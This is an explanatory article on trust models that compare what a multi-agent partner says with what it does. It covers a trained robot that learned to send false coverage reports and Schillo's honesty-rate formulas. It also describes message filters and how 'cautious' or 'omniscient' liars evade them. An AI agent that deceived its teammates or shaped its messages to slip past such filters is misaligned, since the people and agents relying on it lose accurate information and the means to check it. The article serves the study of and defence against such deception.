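# Detecting deceptive advisers in cooperative tasks: trust models that compare what a partner says with what it does

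## What a deceptive adviser is and what a trust model estimates

A trust model is a procedure by which one agent estimates how far it can rely on another. An agent is anything that observes, decides and acts, such as a robot, a program or a person. Agents need this estimate when they share a task and each sees only part of it, because one must then act on what another says before anybody can check it. Researchers in game theory and in multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how several decision-makers interact, have worked on the problem for decades. It has recently become a practical problem because, as *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) points out, AI agents in production systems now act on one another's output with limited human review.

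In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), six simulated robots have to visit every free cell of a floor plan with obstacles. A robot earns a reward for entering a cell that no robot has covered before. Each robot knows only the obstacles around it, its own position and the cells it has covered, so the robots exchange messages about what they have seen. The researchers first trained all six to maximise the team's total reward. Then they replaced one with a robot that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the other five kept their old behaviour.

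The newcomer learned to send false coverage reports. Its average return (the reward it collected over a run) reached 103.7, compared with 45.5 for a self-interested robot that could not send messages. The cooperative robots' returns fell from 67.1 each to 45.6. To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the cooperative robots' messages until it could reconstruct the map behind each one. When they applied the decoder to the newcomer's messages, it produced maps that did not match what the robot had covered. The newcomer was therefore using the team's own code to send false reports, which made its teammates' internal estimates of the total coverage wrong.

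The robot that sends a report is an *adviser*, and the robots that choose their next move partly based on it are *receivers*. If the adviser had said that it would sweep the east corridor next, or that it was covering ground for the team, it would have made an *announcement*, a non-binding statement of what an agent will do or is trying to achieve. Reports and announcements are both *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "Nonverifiable" applies to the moment of sending. Much of what advisers say can be checked later, and trust models depend on those later checks.

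A receiver could ignore everything an adviser says. Farrell and Rabin show that this is always consistent with rational play, since an adviser whom nobody heeds loses nothing by sending meaningless messages. But ignoring messages can hurt performance. In a variant of the coverage task where only one half of the map counted, cooperative robots averaged 52.9 with messages and 38.9 without. With the self-interested robot among them and sending its reports, the cooperative robots averaged 34.8. A trust model is meant to keep scores near 52.9 within reach without risking a drop to 34.8.

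### How the robot learned to mislead

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward than expected. The expectation comes from a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from a situation or an action. Designers usually count later rewards for less, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

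G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor affects whether an adviser gains by lying. Suppose a lie earns the adviser 2 extra points now but loses it 1 point in each of the next three rounds, because its partners stop listening. With γ = 0.9, the discounted losses total 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 points, which is more than the lie earns. With γ = 0.5, they total only 0.88, so the adviser comes out ahead by lying.

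When several agents learn at once, each one's reward depends on the others' policies, so every change in one policy alters the problem the rest face. Blumenkamp and Prorok used this dependence to train a self-interested robot. Their training rule took in the actions of all the robots and reinforced any messages that led teammates to raise the sender's own return. The objective left out the other robots' rewards but did not explicitly reward lying.

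The newcomer lost its advantage once the cooperative robots could keep learning in its presence. Their return recovered to 60.8, while the newcomer's fell to 32.9, less than it had earned without communication. This is encouraging, but the team had trained for a long time against this one robot, and a receiver who meets a stranger has not had that training. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) studies the same coverage task and proposes filtering messages as a defence.

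### Deception and its look-alikes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the deceiver does so to achieve some further goal. This addition is useful for joint tasks because a receiver who knows what an adviser stands to gain can guess which of its statements deserve doubt.

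An adviser can deceive without saying anything false. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true but misleading, because she had a date with him the night before. An adviser robot could do the same by reporting accurately on three empty rooms and leaving out the fourth.

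Intentions and beliefs are awkward things to ascribe to a trained policy. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, therefore define both through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the effect already been in place. An adviser then deceives a receiver about some proposition when

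1. the adviser intends to bring about the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false,
3. the adviser does not believe it.

In their worked example, the players never speak. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. An attacker wants to attack only if the defender is weak. In one equilibrium, the defender always stands its ground and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender who stands firm creates a false belief through its actions. This is a problem for any method that treats actions as a reliable standard for checking words, because an agent can choose its actions to mislead too.

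The coverage robot fits the definition fairly well. Its training rule shaped its messages by their effect on teammates' choices, which is close to what Ward and colleagues mean by intention, and the teammates ended up with wrong maps. Testing whether the robot "believed" its own report would require checking whether it moved according to the true map or the false one.

Suppose a report marks a storeroom as covered and a receiver finds it untouched. Deception is one explanation among several. The message may have arrived garbled, as in Ward and colleagues' case of a submarine that sends the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel. The adviser may have made an honest mistake, like their tennis umpire, who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but not this time. It may generally be poor at mapping. Or, if the statement was an announcement ("I will do the storeroom next"), the adviser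 may have meant it and then found the door locked. The receiver sees the same mismatch in each case, but over many cases noise and clumsiness should produce errors regardless of who benefits, whereas a deceiver's errors should tend to benefit the deceiver. Even so, Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still lists telling mistakes from intentional deviations among the things agents need to do better. A receiver who classes a cooperative partner as deceptive raises a *false alarm*.

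Sarkadi reports a fairly strong consensus in research on people that cues such as a message's tone or the sender's manner improve the detection of deceit only slightly over chance. This is one reason to look at an adviser's record instead.

### Statements about actions, goals and the world

How soon a receiver can build a record of an adviser depends on what the adviser talks about. The receiver can check a statement about the adviser's own next action ("I will take the east corridor") almost at once. In this *consistency check*, the receiver compares the adviser's next move with what the announcement led it to expect.

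Nobody can observe a goal directly, so the receiver of a statement about one has to infer the goal from a run of actions, by working out which goals would make those actions sensible. Researchers call this method inverse planning. It is a form of *theory of mind*, the modelling of another agent's beliefs and goals, which may include the other agent's model of oneself. Blumenkamp and Prorok's third task shows why an agent might lie about its goal. Sixteen robots each had to reach an assigned destination without colliding, and their messages encoded a map that included the destination. The self-interested robot sent false messages in this task too, and its return rose from 17.8 to 37.7.

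A statement about the world, such as "the storeroom is covered", can be checked only once the truth is known, which may be within a minute, after the decision it was meant to inform, or never.

Farrell and Rabin make a related distinction between talk about private information and talk about intentions. For either kind, a listener should ask whether the speaker would want the claim believed if it were true, and whether the speaker would also want it believed if it were false. A claim is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. For intentions, the listener should also ask whether the speaker, once believed, would have reason to follow through. If so, the message is *self-committing*. "I'm off to the Italian place", said to a friend who wants to eat together, is both self-signalling and self-committing.

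People also seem less willing to lie about their own actions than about facts they know. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2012, *Lying about what you know or about what you do?*) ran a one-shot game in which one of two players knew the return on contributing to a common pot and could send the other a message. Theory predicts that the wording should not matter, but informed players lied less often when they talked about their own contribution than when they talked about the return. Their contributions were unobserved, so fear of being checked cannot explain the difference. A human adviser's good record on promises may therefore overstate how honest their reports about the world are. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a trained policy would show the same difference.

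### Why a cooperative task can contain a deceiver

Advisers most often deceive because they gain from working with their partners but also compete with them for part of the reward. The coverage robots, for example, earned rewards from a limited number of cells. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the robots so that they no longer competed for cells, the self-interested robot's messages no longer affected performance.

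The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of mixed motives. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the payoff table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Farrell and Rabin use different payoffs, ranked in the same order, to show why a promise does not help. Suppose A says "I will cooperate", and B would cooperate if convinced and defect otherwise. Being believed is worth 3 points to A if A means to keep the promise (3 instead of 0) and 4 points if A means to break it (5 instead of 1). The promise is not self-signalling, because A wants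 to be believed either way, and it is not self-committing, because A still gains by breaking it if B believes it.

Theory is less settled where the conflict is milder. Two hunters do best by hunting stag together, but each would want the other to hunt stag even if he planned to catch rabbits himself. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that "I will hunt stag" is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has weight but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. They also note that people lie less than game theory would lead us to expect. All these results concern a single round. When the same players meet again, a player who breaks a promise can lose the other's cooperation, and the receiver can check the sender's past behavior.

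A deceiver may also hold a hidden role. In party games such as Avalon, some players secretly belong to the other side and only pretend to cooperate from the start. An outsider may also have taken over a loyal member. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) addresses this kind of threat in a system that combines sensor data from several agents. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats compromised agents as a cyber-security problem and uses trust models to estimate whether an uncompromised agent is competent and worth relying on. The coverage robot falls under neither category, because nobody had hacked it and it was very good at its job.

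### Competence, willingness and honesty

In trust models, *trustworthiness* is the receiver's estimate of the probability that a given announcement will be honoured or a given piece of advice is sound. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) condenses an agent's history of promises into one quantity used to decide whether to deal with that agent at all. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation can also trust its own agents because it knows where they came from, and a partner's agents because an agreement binds their owners. With strangers' agents, it can only infer trustworthiness from behaviour, and that inference is easy to manipulate.

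A trust model's estimate mixes three qualities. Competence is the ability to do a task or know a fact. Willingness is the readiness to act for the common good. Honesty, in the narrow sense that an observer can judge from a record, is agreement between what an agent says and what it does or believes. A player who announces defection and then defects is honest but unwilling, and a partner can plan around the defection. A trust model therefore has to separate the *honesty rate*, how often an agent does what it announced, from the *cooperation rate*, the share of rounds in which it cooperates, whatever it announced. An observer can measure both in the disclosed prisoner's dilemma, in which players announce their moves before making them.

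Some philosophers would say that honesty requires more than this. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) hold that an act is honest insofar as it gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in their joint activity, so honesty depends partly on the agent's willingness to cooperate. They would also reserve the word for systems that it is apt to treat as persons. A receiver deciding which corridor to search doesn't need to settle whether its adviser is such a system, but their account is useful here because it does not count advisers like Mary as honest, even though they would pass a simple comparison of words with facts.

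The cost of merging the qualities shows up in a small calculation with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(deceptive | false report) = P(false report | deceptive) × P(deceptive) / P(false report)

Suppose a receiver initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is deceptive. A deceptive adviser's reports are false 60% of the time, while a cooperative adviser's are false 5% of the time because of noise and error. If one report turns out to be false, the probability that the adviser is deceptive rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or 57%. A second false report, if independent of the first, raises it to 94%.

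Now suppose the sensors are bad, so even a cooperative adviser is wrong 30% of the time. The same false report raises the probability of deception only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 18%. The chance that the *next* report is correct is still almost the same, at 64% with good sensors and 65% with bad ones. A model that outputs only this number, or a single score from 0 to 1 that blends competency with integrity, as MATE's does, does not distinguish the two advisers. The distinction matters because better sensors or a second reading would help with the adviser that is probably just inaccurate, but not with one that benefits from the error.

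## Counting kept and broken announcements

Freight companies could often save money by swapping jobs, since a delivery that is costly for one may fit easily into another's route. But a company that hands a job to a competitor cannot be sure of getting one back, so it tends to keep even jobs that suit it badly. *Vertrauen und Betrug in Multi-Agenten Systemen* (Schillo, 2000), a German research report on trust and deceit among software agents, proposes a remedy for such cases. Each agent counts how often the others did what they announced and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the next offer is genuine.

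Schillo, Funk and Rovatsos (2000) presented the model to English-speaking readers in *Using Trust for Detecting Deceitful Agents in Artificial Societies*. They object that many multi-agent systems assume every agent has goodwill, which is dangerous in an open system, where strangers can join.

### Earlier formulas for trust

The idea that trust is a probability comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whose definition Erriquez (2012), in *Computational Models of Trust*, singles out as the most interesting one for computer science. Gambetta defines trusting someone to do something as assigning a certain subjective probability to their doing it, before one can monitor the action and when one's own choice depends on it. A program can store this probability as a number between 0 and 1 and update it.

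Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, had already written a formalism that programmers could build into an agent. It distinguishes an agent's general trust in a partner from its trust in that partner in a particular situation. As Schillo sets out the formulas, the agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a threshold:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

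threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

Schillo points out that importance, oddly, never changes the decision as long as it is positive, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. For example, suppose utility is 0.8, general trust 0.6, perceived risk 0.3 and perceived competence 0.4. The agent compares 0.48 with 0.30 if importance is 1, and 0.24 with 0.15 if importance is 0.5. It cooperates in both cases.

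Marsh tried the formalism on agents that moved around a simulated space and played the prisoner's dilemma with those they met. Agents that trusted each other often ended up playing together, but Marsh ran each experiment only once and placed the agents at random, so Schillo considers the result statistically unsafe. The agents also could not announce what they were going to do, so there was no deceit to detect.

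In 1998, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone offered a richer account that, according to Schillo's summary, treats trust as a set of beliefs that the partner can do the task, intends to do it, and will achieve the goal as a result. The numerical version multiplies four degrees of belief, one each for the partner's opportunity, ability, intention and persistence in that intention. If each is 0.9, trust is about 0.66. An agent should then delegate the task if it expects more from delegating than from doing the work itself.

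Castelfranchi and Falcone did not explain how an agent should work out the figure for intention. Schillo's model supplies that figure and sets the other factors to 1, so every agent in the model can do what it offers and a broken offer can only be a lie. A receiver outside the model would still have to tell deceit from incompetence.

### The disclosed prisoner's dilemma

In the disclosed prisoner's dilemma, both players announce a move and then make their real moves at the same time. The payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game.

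Schillo also lets the agents choose their partners. Each agent starts with 20 points, and a round has five steps:

1. Every agent pays one point to take part. An agent with no points left drops out of the game.
2. The agents line up in random order. The first in line announces its move, and the others either decline or reply with announcements of their own. The agent at the front may question a few others about the candidates before it picks one. The pair then leaves the line and the next agent has its turn. Anyone left without a partner gets the point back.
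3. The partners make their binding moves.
4. Each agent sees what its neighbours announced and what they then played.
5. The players collect their payoffs.

The fourth step is a consistency check, which lets an agent learn that another one lies without having been cheated itself. The game has no court or referee, so liars suffer only when others stop choosing them. This penalty can be severe. Schillo notes that an agent whom everyone avoids has no way back unless newcomers join the society. The same would happen to a cooperative agent that the others had wrongly classed as deceptive.

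### From two rates to one probability

The receiver estimates each possible partner's cooperation rate *A*, which Schillo calls altruism, and its honesty rate *E* (for the German *Ehrlichkeit*). For now, *E* covers only the rounds in which the partner has decided to be selfish.

A partner first chooses whether to cooperate. With probability *A* it cooperates and says so, since announcing defection would only put others off. If it chooses to defect, it must also decide whether to admit it. It defects and announces it with probability (1 − *A*) × *E*, and promises to cooperate but defects with probability (1 − *A*) × (1 − *E*).

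A receiver who hears an offer to cooperate can rule out the branch in which the partner admits defection. Two branches remain, and the trustworthiness of the offer is the share that belongs to the sincere one:

V = A / (A + (1 − A)(1 − E))

This is Bayes' rule again. The odds that a partner will cooperate are *A* to 1 − *A* before it speaks, and an offer multiplies them by 1/(1 − *E*). If the partner admits three quarters of its defections, an offer from it therefore quadruples these odds.

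Schillo works through three partners, Q, R and S. It is easiest to see what the formula does by imagining 240 typical rounds with each:

| Partner | Cooperates | Admits defection | Breaks an offer | Offers kept (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q** (A = 2/3, E = 3/4) | 160 | 60 | 20 | 160 of 180 = 0.889 |
| **R** (A = 1/3, E = 0.8) | 80 | 128 | 32 | 80 of 112 = 0.714 |
| **S** (A = 3/4, E = 1/4) | 180 | 15 | 45 | 180 of 225 = 0.8 |

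A receiver who looked only at honesty would pick R, whose offers are the least reliable of the three. R admits most of its defections, but it defects so often that the ones it conceals make up a large part of its offers. A receiver who looked only at the cooperation rate would pick S, which breaks one offer in five. Q has the most reliable offers, although it is second on both measures.

After subtracting the one-point stake, a receiver who cooperates gains 2 points if the partner keeps its word and loses 1 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 2V − (1 − V), or 3V − 1, which is positive whenever V exceeds 1/3. V is well above 1/3 for all three partners, so playing with any of them is better than sitting out. But the receiver gains more with Q, averaging 1.67 points a round, than with S (1.40) or R (1.14).

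V applies only after a partner makes an offer. R makes 112 offers in 240 rounds and Q makes 180. This difference hardly matters in Schillo's game, because the receiver chooses again each round and can ignore R whenever R announces defection. But a freight company that had to sign a year's contract with one partner would find the difference very important, and would want to know the cooperation rate too.

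### Which rounds count towards honesty

The formula works only if *E* means honesty after a selfish choice. Schillo's formal definition instead divides the number of rounds in which the agent did what it announced by the number of all rounds. That total includes rounds in which the agent cooperated, and in the tree a cooperating agent is always honest.

With *E* defined over all rounds, the share of rounds with a broken offer is simply 1 − *E*, and the formula becomes

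V = A / (A + 1 − E)

In the worked examples, Q's trustworthiness then falls from 0.889 to 8/11, or about 0.727, and R's from 0.714 to 0.625. S becomes impossible, because an agent that cooperates in three quarters of its rounds keeps its word in at least those rounds and so cannot have an overall honesty rate of 1/4. Schillo describes the rates of cooperation and honesty as independent, which can be true of honesty after a selfish choice but not of honesty over all rounds.

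The simulated agents behave as the tree requires. Each draws a random number to decide whether to cooperate, and draws a second one for honesty only if the first made it selfish. But the receivers estimate honesty as the share of honest rounds among all the rounds they know about, and putting that figure into the original formula makes them too trusting. Q is honest in 220 of its 240 rounds, or 92%, which gives a trustworthiness of 0.96. The receiver would expect Q to break 4% of its offers, when the true figure is 11%. For S the estimate is 0.94 instead of 0.8. The error is largest, in relative terms, for agents that usually cooperate, because the formula multiplies the risk of a lie by 1 − *A* a second time.

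A receiver can avoid the problem by counting offers directly. V is the number of offers kept divided by the number of offers made, as the last column of the table shows. Any complete observation in Schillo's game contains enough information to do this, since an agent that defected after announcing something else must have broken an offer. The separate rates are still worth keeping because they distinguish an unwilling partner from a dishonest one.

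Even with the right definition, the honesty rate can be misleading on its own. One of the simulated agents cooperates 99% of the time and admits only 1% of its defections. By this measure it is among the least honest agents in the society, yet it keeps 99% of its offers to cooperate. Another agent cooperates 1% of the time and admits 99% of its defections. It almost never lies, but it keeps only about half of its few offers to cooperate (V = 0.50).

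The tree leaves out partners that intend to cooperate but fail, like the robot that finds the storeroom locked. Such failures would be common elsewhere. A count of kept offers would still predict how often such a partner keeps its offers, but it would record the failures as lies.

### What the simulations tested

Schillo's simulated society had 40 agents, two for each combination of five cooperation rates (0.01, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.99) and four rates of honesty after a selfish choice (0.01, 0.33, 0.66 and 0.99). One agent in each pair relied only on its own observations. The other could also question witnesses, and it stored their reports in a network that Schillo calls TrustNet. Witnesses sometimes held back good reports about their rivals, and TrustNet was meant to correct for that.

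In the basic set-up, an agent could observe three other agents per round and question four. A simulation lasted 50 rounds, and Schillo averaged the results over 100 runs, except in the most demanding series, which had only 50. The eight series, each with a different set-up, took about 29,000 hours of computing time.

Schillo puts the advantage of agents that questioned witnesses at more than 15% after twenty rounds. The benefit went mainly to agents with cooperation rates of 0.50 or more. After collecting data for about ten rounds, these agents typically scored 15 to 20% more points than their counterparts without witnesses. The most selfish agents had no measurable gain. An agent's own honesty had little effect on its gain.

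Schillo also measured how far each agent's estimates of the others' cooperation rates were from the true rates. By round 12, the error was about 20% smaller for agents with TrustNet than for those without it, and it was still more than 10% smaller at the end. The measure did not include honesty or V, so it could not show whether the receivers were too trusting in the way described above.

It would be easy to read the 15% as a success for the trustworthiness formula, but both groups used that formula to choose partners. The only difference between them was the witnesses' reports, so the gain must come from the extra information. Two other series of simulations fit this explanation:

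- When agents could observe nine others per round instead of three, the largest gain from TrustNet fell from over 15% to a little over 10%. Agents who see more for themselves have less to learn from witnesses.
- Raising the number of witnesses from two to four added roughly 5 to 10 percentage points to the gain. Going on to eight or twelve added much less.

None of the simulations compared agents that used V with agents that ranked their partners by honesty or cooperation alone, so the case for the formula rests on the derivation and the worked examples. That is reasonable support for a result in probability theory, provided the agents behave as the tree assumes.

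The simulations also give some idea of how much agents gain from deception when others keep count. Among the agents without witnesses, the most selfish ones earned points quickly while nobody knew them, then almost stopped earning. The more often they admitted their intentions, the worse they did, and those with an honesty rate of 0.99 never had the early rise. Agents that nearly always cooperated started slowly, then gained steadily once they had found each other.

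Even so, most of these cooperative agents had fewer points at round 50 than agents with cooperation rates of 0.50 or 0.75. The exception was the agent with 0.99 on both measures, which led the equally honest agents from round 15 onwards. The others in that group nearly always said so when they meant to defect, so they could seldom gain from a false offer. Among less honest agents, occasional betrayal still earned more points over 50 rounds than almost constant cooperation.

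In another series, Schillo gave TrustNet to all 40 agents. The selfish agents scored clearly worse than selfish agents with TrustNet in the mixed society, while the cooperative agents scored about the same. Schillo infers that the selfish agents had been profiting from the less informed half of the population. This suggests that a receiver's safety depends partly on how much it knows compared with other receivers, since a deceiver can move on to one that knows less.

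All these agents had fixed rates. They did not become more selfish when they met a trusting partner, and the stakes never changed. Their past behaviour was therefore a fair sample of their future behaviour, which is the best case for any method based on counting.

### Short records and long ones

Schillo's estimates are plain fractions. A partner that has kept three offers out of three scores 1.0, and one that has kept 90 out of 100 scores 0.9. Most people would still feel safer with the second, because three offers are very little evidence.

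Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, base reputation scores on the beta distribution, which can express this difference. Instead of settling on a single figure for how often a partner keeps its offers, the receiver considers every possible rate *p* between 0 and 1 and asks how plausible each one is. If all rates seem equally plausible at the start, then after *r* kept offers and *s* broken ones the plausibility of each rate is proportional to

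pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ

This is a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. Its average is also the probability that the partner will keep its next offer:

V = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary kept offer and one imaginary broken offer to the record. A complete stranger starts at 1/2. For the two partners above it gives:

| Record | Plain fraction | Beta average | Range with 95% probability |
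|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 kept | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| 90 of 100 kept | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The order has reversed, and the ranges show how much less the receiver knows about the newcomer, whose record is short. If the task requires a partner that keeps at least 80% of its offers, the newcomer has a 59% probability of qualifying, compared with about 99% for the established partner.

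The correction also makes a receiver slower to reject a partner. S keeps 80% of its offers, so there is a one in five chance that it breaks the first one. A receiver using plain fractions would then rate S at 0 and refuse to play with it again. The beta average after one broken offer is 1/3, where playing and sitting out are equally good in Schillo's game. A second broken offer would lower the average to 1/4, and the receiver would then sit out.

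But the reversed order in the table depends on the starting assumption. If the receiver has found most strangers reliable, it might start with nine imaginary kept offers and one broken one. The newcomer then scores 12/13 (0.92) and the established partner 99/110 (0.90), so the newcomer is ahead again. The starting assumption barely changes a score based on 100 real observations, but it changes one based on three enough to decide the ranking. A receiver should therefore base the assumption on how strangers have behaved in the same setting, if it has such data.

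The receiver's estimate also depends on which announcements it counts. If a partner has announced defection 20 times and defected each time, counting every announcement gives it a record of 20 out of 20 and a beta average of 21/22, or 0.95. But the partner has never offered to cooperate, so there is no evidence about whether it would keep such an offer. Counting only offers to cooperate leaves the average at 1/2, the same as for a stranger. The beta distribution cannot correct for counting the wrong announcements, and a longer record of announced defections makes the receiver more confident in its estimate without showing whether the partner would keep an offer to cooperate.

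For a single round, the receiver needs only the average. The expected gain is 3V − 1 however wide the range around V is, so with even starting odds the established partner is better by 0.28 points. The width matters when many rounds remain. On the same assumptions, there is a 36% chance that the newcomer is more reliable, and a receiver who never tries it will not find out. One more round would seldom show which partner is better, but several might, and the benefit of a better partner would last for the rest of the game. In Schillo's game the receiver can also watch while its neighbours take the risk, but if they all wait, the newcomer gets no games and its record stays at three.

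## Judging whether an action fits a stated goal

A robot that says "I am covering ground for the team" might go east, go north or wait for a teammate to pass, and any of these could be sensible given that goal. So the receiver has to predict what an agent with the stated goal would do in the partner's position before it can check whether the partner's action fits.

Most goals allow several reasonable moves, so a trust model usually assigns a probability to each move the partner might make. A single action therefore seldom proves or refutes a stated goal, but it can be more or less likely under that goal than under the goals the partner might be hiding.

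### Predicting actions from goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a method for this as a model of how people interpret one another's behaviour. The observer starts by working out how an agent would plan to reach a given goal. In the paper's mazes, an agent loses 1 point for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal one and 1 for standing still, until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The observer then gives each possible next action a value equal to minus the total points the agent would expect to lose in reaching the goal if it took that action.

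Real agents make detours and mistakes, so Baker and colleagues assume that an agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

An agent like this is *noisily rational*. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it takes the best action. The observer computes these probabilities for every candidate goal and then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

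P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer divides each goal's value by the total over all candidate goals to get probabilities that add up to 1.

In one maze, an agent starts to the left of a wall that rises from the bottom edge, with goal A in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. If the wall is solid, the agent has to go round the top to reach either goal, so the detour doesn't help the observer tell which one it is heading for. If the wall has a gap in the middle, an agent heading for B would have gone through it, so going round the top is evidence against B.

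Sixteen people watched animations of such mazes, which paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the agent's goal never changed correlated with their ratings at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model that let the agent change its goal along the way correlated at 0.97. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path before judging what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

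A receiver that assumes fixed goals would therefore misread a partner who announces a goal in good faith and later drops it. A receiver can allow for such changes, but the higher the probability it assigns to them, the less weight it gives to older actions. These correlations measure agreement with human judgement, which may be wrong, and nobody in the mazes had a reason to mislead the observer.

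### Comparing the stated goal with a hidden one

To test an announcement, the receiver needs at least two candidate goals, the stated one and one that the partner might be hiding. Suppose the partner says that it is covering ground for the team, and the receiver suspects that it wants the northern rooms for itself. At a junction, the partner can go east or north. For a robot with the team goal, east is worth 0.85 points more than north. For a robot that wants the northern rooms, east is worth 0.41 points less. With β = 1, the formula gives:

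| | Goes east | Goes north |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated goal** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Hidden goal** | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Likelihood ratio** | 1.75 | 0.5 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the action under the stated goal divided by its probability under the hidden one. If the partner goes east, the ratio is 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. For a receiver who was 90% sure of the stated goal, this raises the odds in favour of that goal from 9:1 to 15.75:1 and lowers the probability of the hidden goal from 10% to 6%. If the partner had gone north, the odds would have fallen to 4.5:1 and the probability of the hidden goal would have risen to 18%.

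A single move east or north can't show conclusively which goal a partner has, because a partner with the hidden goal still goes east 40% of the time and a partner with the stated goal goes north 30% of the time. An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios from successive actions, and needs fewer actions to reach a conclusion when the two goals lead to more different behavior.

The result also depends on β. If the receiver assumes β = 2, the probabilities of going east become 0.84 and 0.31, and a single step north raises the probability of the hidden goal to 33% instead of 18%. A receiver who overestimates how consistently its partner acts will therefore suspect the partner too quickly.

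An improbable action can still be evidence for the stated goal. Suppose a partner with the stated goal would take a side passage 5% of the time, and a partner with the hidden goal 1% of the time. Taking the passage then multiplies the odds in favour of the stated goal by five. But the comparison depends on the list of hidden goals. If the partner's real goal is missing from the list, the receiver will favour whichever listed goal fits least badly.

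### Filtering messages without looking at actions

*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, by Rupert Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, describes the first defence for the coverage robots, a filter that learns what honest messages look like without considering goals or actions. Each robot sends a short code that compresses what it sees. Robots close together see overlapping parts of the floor, so their codes should agree in ways that depend on their relative positions. The filter learns this pattern from cooperative robots. A receiver then compares the hypotheses that a given neighbour is truthful or untruthful, and weights that neighbour's messages by the resulting probability.

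The researchers tested the filter against four kinds of bad sender. A *faulty* one sends errors without any aim. A *naive* one has learned to manipulate the team but knows nothing of any filter. A *cautious* one suspects that there is a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. An *omniscient* one has trained against the actual filter. In a task where six agents had to classify a shared scene, the cooperative agents' accuracy was:

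| | No bad sender | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| **Reject unusually large codes** | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | – |
| **Learned filter** | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

A crude rule that rejects large codes, applied to each message separately, stopped the naive sender but gave the cautious one full weight, whereas the learned filter stopped both.

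In the coverage task, the researchers measured how much of the floor the team had covered after 58 steps, the time six perfectly efficient robots would need to finish. A fully cooperative team covered 70.4%. With one naive liar and no filter, the team covered 44.5%, about the same as robots that ignored each other and wandered towards uncovered cells. The filter raised coverage to 64.9%, or to 56.5% if the liar had trained against the filter.

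The researchers also explain that a capable liar can make its messages arbitrarily similar to honest ones, so a filter of this type that hardly disturbs an honest team cannot reliably catch every liar. To narrow the liar's options, they suggest that a receiver could consider all of a neighbour's earlier messages or check whether the neighbour's behaviour is consistent with what it claims to have seen.

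### The value-gap test

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, developed a behaviour check in which the receiver works out what it would do in the partner's place and compares that with what the partner does. The goal is implicit here, since every robot on the team is supposed to work for the team.

1. The partner sends its observation in readable form along with its usual code.
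2. The receiver puts itself in the situation that the partner has reported and finds the action that its own policy would choose there.
3. At the next step, the receiver sees what the partner did. It uses its own value function to compute the gap: the value of its own best action minus the value of the partner's action, both in the reported situation.
4. If the gap is no larger than a set threshold, the receiver counts a match. Otherwise it counts a mismatch.
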